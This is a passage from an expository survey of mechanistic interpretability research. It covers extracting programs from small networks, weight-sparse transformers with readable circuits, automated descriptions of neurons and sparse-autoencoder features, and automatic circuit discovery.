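Next, MIPS simplifies the hidden state. A network that stores two numbers, p and q, could instead store p + q and p − q and compensate in later steps without changing any output. Training produces one of these equivalent forms more or less at random, so MIPS transforms the state into a standard form and rounds weights that are very close to whole numbers. Without this step, the program for a network that adds up the last five inputs was correct but no use to a reader, because it was full of constants such as 480 and −187. With it, the program gives the same answers by storing five numbers and adding them.

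The third step turns the state into integers or bits. Suppose one number in the state only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2 and keep only the integers. In other networks the states form clusters, and MIPS treats four clusters as two bits. It tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this search quickly becomes impractical as the number of bits grows.

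Now f and g are tables of integers or bits, and MIPS searches for the simplest formula that fits each table (symbolic regression). It then inserts the formulas into a Python loop. In the network that adds two binary numbers, the two bits turned out to be the output digit and the carry, although nobody had told the network about carrying. The program computes the digit as the exclusive-or of the carry and the two input digits, and sets the next carry to 1 if at least two of the three are 1. Michaud and colleagues also proved, partly by hand, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which they could hardly have done for the network itself.

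MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks that recurrent networks had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 from examples. MIPS alone solved 13 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19.

The comparison between MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo is a poor measure of which performs better. GPT-4 Turbo got ten input-output examples and three attempts, whereas the networks trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Language models have also become much better at programming since January 2024. The more lasting difference is that GPT-4 Turbo performed program induction without access to the network, while MIPS derives its program from the network's hidden states.

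MIPS failed on 30 of 62 tiny networks that all did their task perfectly, and this is the more relevant figure for interpretability. Many of the 32 tasks it solved are also similar. Seven only require repeating a current or earlier item, and six more require adding up the last few. MIPS failed on finding a minimum or maximum, on balanced brackets, and on cumulative addition modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

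Michaud and colleagues traced the failures to two main causes. In some networks the states were slightly noisy, so a few table entries were wrong and no simple formula fitted, although a person looking at the table could see the rule. Other networks used continuous quantities. For example, a network that finds the most frequent digit can keep a running quantity that isn't limited to a small set of values, and rounding it to integers destroys the mechanism.

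### Formulas for continuous quantities

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which combines ideas from Transformer Programs and MIPS and can handle continuous quantities. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Attention heads only move numbers from one position to another, and each small MLP takes two numbers and returns one. As in Transformer Programs, training starts with blends of options and gradually narrows each blend to one option.

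After training, an automatic procedure describes each part. For a head, it checks whether the head always attends a fixed number of positions back or to the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. For an MLP, it uses symbolic regression, which is much easier with only two inputs. The procedure then works backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its description until only the inputs remain. Zhang, Bi and colleagues report results comparable to those of MIPS on the discrete tasks that both methods can attempt, as well as programs for tasks with continuous intermediate values.

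Their procedure gives up part of the original guarantee, because the program only approximates the network. It also generates only two kinds of hypothesis about a head. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found heads that matched neither pattern, but concluded that on their tasks these heads were redundant or contributed almost nothing. Such heads could matter on harder tasks, and someone would then have to add new kinds of hypothesis by hand.

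Ziming Liu, also of the MIPS team, and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks in 2024. An ordinary network learns a weight for each connection and applies the same nonlinear function at every neuron, whereas a Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a function of one variable for each connection, and its neurons only add their inputs. Researchers can plot each learned function, and a program can replace it with the best match from a library of functions such as sines, squares and exponentials. For the earlier task of finding how far apart a and b are, such a network could learn the functions a and −b on two connections, add them, and learn the absolute value on a third, which gives |a − b|.

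A familiar weakness of fitting formulas to curves is that the fitted formula may describe the network well on the training range but badly outside it. For example, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003 between −0.5 and 0.5, so a program fitting slightly noisy data from that range could choose either one. At x = 3, they differ by more than 1.6.

A simpler option is to let a network learn a task and then look for a program that does the same thing. Abhinav Verma and colleagues did this in 2018 for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. They trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched a domain-specific language of simple controllers for a program that behaved like the network, using the network's actions in each situation to guide the search. People can read the program and use it in place of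 the network but, as with any distillation, it isn't evidence of how the network chose its actions.

### Learning to decompile

Tracr can be used to generate any number of networks paired with the programs they run, and a second network can learn from these pairs to translate weights into code. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, created their training data with a generator that writes random RASP programs. It starts with the tokens and positions, picks one of five RASP functions roughly as often as people use that function, and fills in inputs of the right type. If it can't find suitable inputs, it starts again. Tracr compiles each finished program into weights, and the code and weights together form a training example.

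This approach doesn't need anyone to design a conversion procedure, and a learned decompiler could in principle pick up regularities that people haven't noticed. But its training data is unrepresentative. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, Tracr's networks use only hard attention and often have more layers than they need. Ordinary training produces quite different weights, so a decompiler that works on Tracr's output may fail on other networks. Researchers have built more realistic collections of networks, such as InterpBench, partly for this reason. The random programs in the training data also differ from the ones that networks learn in order to solve a task.

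### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In the most important recent result, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small GPT-2-style transformers that they had trained in the usual way, without designing them to be readable. Their method, described in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, first rewrites the entire network as a program and then removes almost all of that program.

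The rewriting relies on each component adding its output to the residual stream. After one layer with one head, the stream is a sum of five terms: the token, the position, the tokens the head copied, the positions it copied, and the MLP's output. Each term becomes a variable in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that lets a head spread its attention over many positions. The head's attention scores likewise split into four matrices that describe how tokens and positions interact. Each row and column stands for an actual token or position, so a person can read the matrices even if the network's activations look like noise.

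One obstacle is layer normalisation, in which a transformer rescales the stream before a component reads it. The scale depends on the whole stream, so the terms no longer separate cleanly. Huang and colleagues replaced this step with a fixed linear one and continued only if the network's behaviour stayed nearly the same. They proved that if the replacement is exact, the program computes the same function as the network.

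But the program grows quickly with the number of layers. With four heads per layer, a one-layer model gives 56 lines and a four-layer model gives 16,201,616. By the same formula, GPT-2 small would need about 6 × 10³² lines, because each head can pass on every variable from earlier layers. The pruning method therefore avoids writing out the full program and starts by removing large groups of lines. It keeps a line only if removing it changes the output, and tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple ones from a library, such as "the key equals the query". For the task of finding the most frequent token in a string, the method reduced both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program to three lines.

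Some of the resulting programs are clear algorithms. The program for copying a string that has no repeated tokens uses the same induction mechanism that Friedman and colleagues obtained from a constrained network. The sorting program looks for the smallest number larger than the current one, as a person might. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program counts opening and closing brackets and allows the string to end only when the counts are equal.

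The sorting result is some evidence against the view that networks need special designs to be readable. Friedman and colleagues heavily constrained their network and got hundreds of lines of heuristics, whereas Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary one and got a method that can be described in one sentence. The comparison is inexact because Huang and colleagues' networks wrote the sorted list one number at a time, which may be an easier way to sort, and because a single line of D-RASP can contain a matrix with thousands of entries to inspect. Still, it suggests that a constraint can make each part of a network easier to read but the whole harder to understand, if it prevents training from finding a simple solution.

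### When decompiling fails

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program and the network gave the same answer on at least 90% of inputs, including those the network gets wrong. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. Eight of eleven algorithmic tasks had a network that still worked on the longer strings, and decompiling succeeded for all eight but for none of the other three. Of seventeen formal languages (sets of strings that follow a fixed rule, such as balanced brackets), fourteen had a network that worked on the longer strings. Decompiling succeeded for nine of those fourteen and for none of the three remaining languages.

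They take this as evidence that networks that generalise to longer inputs do so because they run short programs. They also say the method isn't at fault when it can't decompile the others, because those networks probably have no short program to find. That is reasonable for some of them, but it doesn't explain every case. Five of the language networks worked on longer strings and still couldn't be decompiled, mostly because they depended on layer normalisation. So when the method fails, researchers can't tell whether the network has no simple program or has one that the method can't extract.

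The link between working on longer strings and being decompilable is also less consistent among networks that differ only in their random starting values. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks. On one copying task, all ten worked on longer strings but only seven could be decompiled. On a task with three interleaved strings, none met the study's 90% standard on longer strings, yet two could be decompiled. The programs were fairly consistent. All ten networks for the most-frequent-token task gave the same program, even though their pruned circuits had seven versions, because a program doesn't record which layer or head performs each step. This is an advantage over a list of heads, because a hypothesis about one network can carry over to another.

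### Whether language has a short program

All of these methods succeed when the network runs a short program, but a language model may not run one. Predicting text requires grammar, many conventions, and many facts about the world, including long tables such as the list of capital cities. Huang and colleagues agree that a language model as a whole is unlikely to be a simple RASP program.

They also failed to decompile some networks at a much smaller scale. Six of their networks were nearly perfect on strings of the training length but failed on longer ones. When the program only had to match the network on the shorter strings, they could decompile three of the six, but still not the other three. So a network can do a simple, well-defined task almost without error even when this method can't find a short program for it. This is a warning for language models, which do many tasks that are neither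 simple nor well defined.

A language model might still contain short programs for particular jobs. Induction heads are the clearest example, since researchers have found them in real language models and their mechanism matches the extracted copying program. Layer normalisation may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. Baroni and colleagues showed in 2025 that trained language models as large as GPT-2 XL can work without it after some fine-tuning, with little loss in performance. Huang and colleagues did not test whether their method can extract such programs from a language model, and leave this to future work.

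A program that describes only one of a network's jobs would be useful, but it wouldn't have the advantages that made running a compiler backwards attractive. It covers only part of the network, so someone must first find that part and specify the inputs for which the program should hold. Other components may interfere, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small, and only further ablation and patching can show whether they do. A program is guaranteed to be right about the mechanism only when it covers the whole network, and so far researchers have obtained such programs only for small networks.

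## Networks with few connections

Engineers can also try to make a network easier to read without forcing it into the form of a program. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained fairly ordinary transformers to predict Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. They hoped that each behaviour would occupy a circuit small enough for a person to understand part by part, and didn't try to describe the whole network.

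On one account of superposition, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network by squeezing that network's features into too few neurons. If so, engineers could try to train the larger sparse network directly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the central bet as training networks with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections per neuron. Each neuron can then read from or write to only a few channels (individual numbers in the residual stream), so the network can't easily spread one concept over many channels.

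Other researchers leave the network dense and learn a new set of features in which its activations look sparse. Gao and colleagues object that this hides complicated computation inside the features, so circuits built from them may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. Gao and colleagues' own circuits consist of the network's neurons and weights.

### Training with most weights at zero

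The networks resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers, 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. After every training step, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the limit is two weights per matrix, then 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. Training still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if an update makes it large enough to be among those kept.

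Training starts with a dense network and gradually tightens the limit on nonzero weights, usually reaching the final number halfway through. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program is also designed to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons stop responding altogether. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, an older method that penalises nonzero weights through a smooth approximation did slightly worse at every level of sparsity.

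Activations are also limited, but much less strictly than weights. At each point where a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, the network keeps only the largest quarter of the values. Stricter limits made the networks less capable without enough gain in readability. One part of the network, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, stays dense. The table stores which tokens usually follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to, and a person can read it directly.

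The training data is Python generated by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. It consists of 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple data would produce interesting circuits in smaller networks, but they didn't test how much it helped. The data may account for some of the circuits' readability, so the same method might produce messier circuits on ordinary text.

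Other researchers have adopted the training method. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses it to make circuits easier to extract and compare, although its main sparse models keep a quarter of their weights.

### Pruning to a target loss

Gao and colleagues wrote twenty tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing Python code. In one, the network must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

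For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest circuit that still performs it. A node in the circuit is a single neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value vector, or one channel at the point where a layer reads it or writes to it. These nodes are much smaller than those of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which are whole attention heads with almost 200,000 weights each. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

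A network with eight layers and 2,048 channels has 65,536 read and write nodes alone, so the program can't try every subset. Gao and colleagues treated the choice as an optimisation problem. Each node gets a number τ between −1 and 1. If τ is above zero, the node stays. Otherwise the program fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text, which is mean ablation. The program then adjusts all the τ values to minimise

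task loss + c × number of nodes kept

The task loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct token, and c sets the penalty for keeping a node. The choice of nodes is the same for every prompt and position, so the result is one circuit for the whole task.

Each node is either kept or removed, and gradient descent can't optimise that choice directly, so Gao and colleagues used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the abrupt switch's slope. After the optimisation, the program searches for the number of nodes at which the loss just meets a target, normally 0.15. At that loss, the network typically gives the right token a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

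The pruned networks were often overconfident or underconfident, so the program also rescales and shifts the final logits. Gao and colleagues weren't sure this step was justified in general. They tuned the pruning settings separately for each model and task, with 256 runs each time.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) had already treated circuit discovery as an optimisation problem, learning masks over the connections of ordinary transformers. Gao and colleagues masked nodes instead because it was computationally simpler, though they would have preferred to prune connections directly.

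Mean ablation also affects which parts of the network the program includes in the circuit. In the task about sets and strings, the two prompts in a pair use the same variable name. If the program replaced activations with those from the other prompt, the part of the network that copies the name would keep working, and the program would leave it out of the circuit as unnecessary. Mean ablation uses averages over all the training text, which remove the name, so the program has to include that part. In early experiments, swapping activations between paired prompts made it much easier to get good scores, but Gao and colleagues found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

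### The string-closing circuit

The clearest result is a circuit for closing strings. The vocabulary has separate tokens for `("` and `('`. The network should complete `print("hello` with `")` and `print('hello` with `')`.

As Gao and colleagues draw it, the circuit starts with two channels, one for double quotation marks and one for single ones. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these into two new channels, 985 and 460. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks in general. Channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. Leaving out the exact weights, the MLP computes

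any quote = double + single

type = double − single

| Token | Double | Single | Any quote (channel 985) | Type (channel 460) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining steps take place in one attention head in layer 10, which uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query is about the same at every position. The head therefore attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the current position. With invented scores of 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of ten other tokens, the mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10), or about 98%, of the attention. The head writes the type into channel 83, where a positive value raises the logit for `")` and a negative value raises the logit for `')`.

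The whole hypothesis has twelve nodes and nine edges. The MLP comes first and contains two channel reads, two neurons and two channel writes. The attention head contains two reads, a query, a key, a value and a write. In a post announcing the paper, Leo Gao wrote that many of the circuits fit easily on a whiteboard, and this one does. In RASP terms, the head selects the position of the quotation mark and aggregates its type.

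Experiments could refute each part of the hypothesis. For example, Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all kinds of training text. This raised the loss by only 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

Gao and colleagues claim to understand how the network closes strings in the task's own prompts, not everything these components do. The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 probably matter elsewhere. For instance, across the training text, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. The circuit as described doesn't explain the near-zero values outside strings, because the head could keep attending to the opening quotation mark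 after the string ends. They also picked channel 83 as a good example, and say that not all nodes have such a consistent meaning.

### Counting brackets and tracking types

Gao and colleagues were less sure about a circuit that decides whether to close a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. This circuit comes from a larger network, which has 475 million weights, including zeros, compared with 118 million in the string-closing network, according to OpenAI's guide to the released code, *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*.

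In Gao and colleagues' account, each `[` token activates a few channels that act as bracket detectors. A head in layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so it averages the detectors' values. It writes this average into channel 1249, which they call the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 raises the logit for `]]` if the value in that channel exceeds a threshold.

An average isn't a count, and the difference leads to two predictions. An unmatched `[` earlier in the code should make a flat list look nested, and a very long nested list should look flat, because its brackets make up a smaller share of the tokens. With an invented threshold of 0.15, the arithmetic looks like this:

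| Input | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Predicted output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

Both predictions were correct. Gao and colleagues caused errors in the network by adding a comment that contained an extra bracket, and they got it to close nested lists wrongly by making the lists longer. They ran the second test on the unpruned network, where the errors tracked the falling value of channel 1249.

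This is better evidence than a low loss on the original prompts, because the hypothesis predicted specific mistakes on inputs nobody had used to find it. It also shows why a short label isn't enough. "Nesting depth" describes what channel 1249 usually indicates, but someone who took it literally would not have expected long lists to cause errors.

Dense networks of similar ability also made the same mistake on long lists. They may average brackets in the same way, in which case studying a sparse network can teach us something about ordinary ones. But different mechanisms can produce the same mistake, so researchers would need to intervene on the dense networks to find out.

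The explanation leaves out much more than the one for strings. Its main components have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They had removed some of these parts as redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked one such simplification by replacing the output of a layer-3 component with a multiple of a layer-2 signal, plus a constant. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero, so most, but not all, of that component's effect was redundant.

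For the task about sets and strings, Gao and colleagues only partly explain a version in which the variable is always called `current`. When the code sets `current = set()`, one head copies the name "current" to the `set()` token. When the name appears again, a second head finds the token carrying that name and copies its type. This is close to the two-step lookup that Friedman and colleagues extracted from their letter-and-number network, and it is encouraging that similar mechanisms appear under different constraints. But here the second head uses three query-key channels and two value channels, and Gao and colleagues say only that they believe the network works this way.

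### Circuit size in sparse and dense networks

To test whether sparsity helps in general, and not only in three circuits chosen for their apparent simplicity, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse network with a dense one that predicted code about equally well, as measured by loss on the training text. They pruned both networks to a range of target losses on every task and averaged the number of remaining edges across tasks. At any given task loss, the sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

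Part of this difference follows from how they measured size. Suppose a circuit keeps ten channels and the ten neurons that read them. In a dense network, all 100 edges between them count towards the circuit's size, while in a sparse network perhaps 15 of those weights are nonzero. The sparse circuit would be much smaller even if both had the same number of nodes. Fewer edges leave less to explain, but a 16-fold reduction in edges doesn't mean that a task involves 16 times fewer neurons. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a replication that counts nodes, still found smaller circuits in most of its comparisons, though it questions whether they describe what the networks do.

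The string-closing circuit, with nine edges, is exceptionally small. Most of the average circuit sizes that Gao and colleagues plot are in the hundreds or thousands of edges. A person had also tidied up the pruning program's result to get down to nine.

To check that the circuits matter, Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside each circuit, and the network could still do the task. When they ablated only the circuit instead, performance collapsed. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary, as those terms are used in activation patching.

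The sufficiency result is weak evidence by itself, because the pruning program had searched for nodes that would pass this test. Casper's complaint that pruning can make even a random network perform a task applies here. The necessity result is more informative, since the program hadn't optimised for it. When the circuits were ablated, other nodes don't seem to have taken over the tasks the way backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Still, both tests concern the circuit as a whole, so they can't show that channel 460 records the type of a quotation mark. Gao and colleagues agree that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

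### Sparsity, size and capability

Setting more weights to zero makes a network less capable. Gao and colleagues trained networks with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and measured capability by the loss on the training text.

| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
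| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

The second row is the most promising result, because making a network more readable doesn't always make it less capable. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible positions for them. Specifying the positions of one million weights takes about 8 million bits if there are 100 million possible positions and about 11 million if there are a billion, so the pattern of connections can store more of what the network has learned. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, which makes it easier to describe.

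Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale sparse networks beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar capability, so the paper explores ways of linking a sparse network to an existing dense one.

Gao and colleagues also measured readability by testing whether they could replace each node's activation with one of two values, on or off, without hurting performance on the task. A node that passes is easier to explain because nobody has to explain how strongly it responds. Larger networks tended to do better on this test, although the results were noisy. Networks with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse, even though their circuits were smaller. So making a network sparser can reduce the number of connections to explain but make the remaining activations harder to describe.

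### What people still did by hand

The pruning program automates most of localisation. Once someone has written a task, the program can find a circuit for it without anyone guessing which components matter. In the indirect-object study, Wang and colleagues found the circuit by hand.

Gao and colleagues did the rest of the work themselves. They wrote the twenty tasks and chose three circuits that looked simple. They removed unnecessary nodes that the program had left in, examined what activated the remaining ones, gave them names such as "quote detector" and checked the names with activation patching. They also worked out that one circuit would make errors on long lists because it averages brackets. This took about a day of a researcher's time per circuit.

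In Casper's terms, people still proposed the hypotheses. The experiments suggest that sparse training makes this easier for a person, although Gao and colleagues didn't time anyone explaining dense circuits for the same tasks. The experiments don't show that a machine could propose hypotheses. A program can return a circuit of twelve nodes and nine edges, but someone still has to recognise that one channel records the type of a quotation mark.

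Gao and colleagues would like to remove another manual step, choosing a task in advance. If every node had a clear meaning and few connections, researchers could name the nodes once and then find circuits by following the edges. Gao and colleagues think this might be possible for the string-closing circuit, whose components have only 41 edges. They think it would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit, and they have similar doubts about the circuit for sets and strings, whose components have 100 edges.

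Understanding more complex behaviours would take much more work. In a comment on Gao's Alignment Forum post, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since he presumed that the circuitry for an AI system's high-level goals involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. According to the paper, the circuits for complex behaviours in more capable networks would be extremely large even if everything went well, and people might need automated interpretability to understand them.

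Gao and colleagues also suspect that a lack of good units to describe has held back automated interpretability, and that sparse circuits could supply those units. Their paper doesn't test this, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, have since tried generating descriptions of single weights automatically.

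## Automating the interpretation of ordinary networks

Gao and colleagues' sparse networks need far more compute than dense ones of similar capability, which is a good reason to automate the interpretation of ordinary networks instead. Interpreting an ordinary network doesn't reduce its capability, and developers who compete on capability don't have to change how they train. The results are also about the models people use, whereas an explanation of a small sparse network may not apply to those models.

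The interpreting models keep improving too. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to describe neurons, predicted that explanations would improve as models became more capable. If so, the same network will yield better hypotheses every year with no extra effort. But an ordinary network's parts may be the wrong things to describe, and a better interpreter doesn't change them. Researchers have tried to get around this by automatically describing single parts, finding circuits and decomposing the weights.

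### Describing neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) carried out the OpenAI project on all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They ran three steps on each neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts in which the neuron is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. GPT-4 reads new excerpts and, given only the description, predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
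3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the first step used five excerpts of 64 tokens each. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, which *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses:

score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

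EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". With invented activations, two descriptions of it would lead to these predictions:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" in "don't stop" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "stop" in "won't stop" | 8 | 10 | 10 |
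| "stop" in "bus stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "slowly" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accurate description scores 0.99 and the broad one scores 0.70. But if "bus stop" isn't among the test words, the broad description also scores 0.99. This is a realistic problem because researchers usually test on a mixture of excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and random excerpts, which rarely contain an unrelated "stop". EleutherAI warns that the score is biased towards descriptions that are too broad.

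Just over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, a yield of about 0.3%. Yield here means the share of examined components whose description passes a test on held-out data. OpenAI said that most of these high-scoring neurons weren't very interesting.

Even this yield is an overestimate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested 300 of the top-scoring descriptions on inputs chosen to expose both false positives and missed activations. Neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they should be, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases where the neurons were active. Among these 300, descriptions with higher original scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

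The project also gives mixed support to the argument from improving interpreters. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions. But Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that this rise was slow, and that scores fell steeply as the network under study got larger. The argument therefore holds only if interpreters improve faster than networks become harder to describe. OpenAI also got better scores by training networks with different activation functions, which is a small piece of evidence for designing networks to be interpretable.

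Correlation says little about whether a neuron's errors matter, so Bills and colleagues preferred an ablation score where they could afford one. They overwrote the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's output changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

If the predicted activations change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. The score comes from an intervention, but even a perfect score wouldn't amount to a mechanistic hypothesis about a behaviour. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The description "active on full stops" fits both cases and leaves out how earlier layers detect the full stop.

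### Describing sparse features

A better interpreter can't find one simple description for a neuron that takes part in several features. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain, the original network stays frozen and the autoencoder can attach to nearly any part of it. In its basic form, it computes

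features = ReLU(encoder × activations + bias)

reconstruction = decoder × features

The autoencoder has many more features than there are neurons, and training minimises the difference between its reconstruction and the original activations while keeping most features at zero. Suppose two neurons store three features at 120-degree angles, as the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is active for all three, but an autoencoder with three features could learn to represent each with a single active feature.

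In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the description of autoencoder features. One of their autoencoders had 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time, for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The language model Llama 3.1 70B described each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating words marked. The researchers found that showing only the strongest examples produced precise descriptions that missed weaker activations, while covering the full range of activation strengths could make the descriptions too vague.

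They also replaced the numerical predictions with easier questions. In detection, a model reads a description and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked words in an excerpt activate it. A description that names the right word but ignores its context can score well on fuzzing but badly on detection, so the two tests catch different mistakes. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the older simulation score.

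Testing feature descriptions costs more than writing them, although Casper considered testing the easier half of the work. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing descriptions for a million features would cost $200. By their figures, checking them all by detection would cost nearly $6,000, and checking them with the older score would cost at least $36,000.

Sparse features scored much higher than neurons. Replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, hardly improved the descriptions, and both models did about as well as a person. Paulo and colleagues caution that they had tuned their instructions for Llama. Still, better units helped far more than a better interpreter, which fits Gao and colleagues' suspicion that a lack of good units has held the field back.

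Some features are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. They therefore also tested descriptions by intervening on features and checking whether the resulting text matched. Features that did badly on fuzzing did slightly better on this test.

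Current pipelines use the same basic steps with newer or cheaper models. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describes a feature in at most 20 words, then predicts how strongly 50 documents activate it. Using one model for both steps is risky because a model that misuses a word when writing a description may misuse it in the same way when checking the description. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) therefore recommends using two different models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, with Qwen and Mistral models testing each other's descriptions. It also adds harder examples, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

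A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, describes a whole activation instead of one feature. One copy of the network turns the activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. But text can be specific enough to identify an activation without explaining it, the objection in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

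The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with sparse autoencoders: duplicated features, features that split into narrower ones, and features that change when training starts from different random values. A description can therefore be accurate about a feature that is partly a product of the autoencoder. Even a correct description of a real feature doesn't explain how the network computes it or what later layers do with it.

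### Finding circuits

The best-known program for automatic localisation is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. A person supplies a task and pairs of prompts, like those used in activation patching. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection between two components, it replaces the clean signal with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the connection corrupted for the rest of the search. The circuit consists of the connections that still carry the clean signal at the end.

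The number of tests depends on the number of connections. In GPT-2 small, each attention head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, so a layer has 36 head inputs. A head in the first layer can only read the initial encoding of the text. Each later layer can also read the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) of every layer before it. Over twelve layers, this gives

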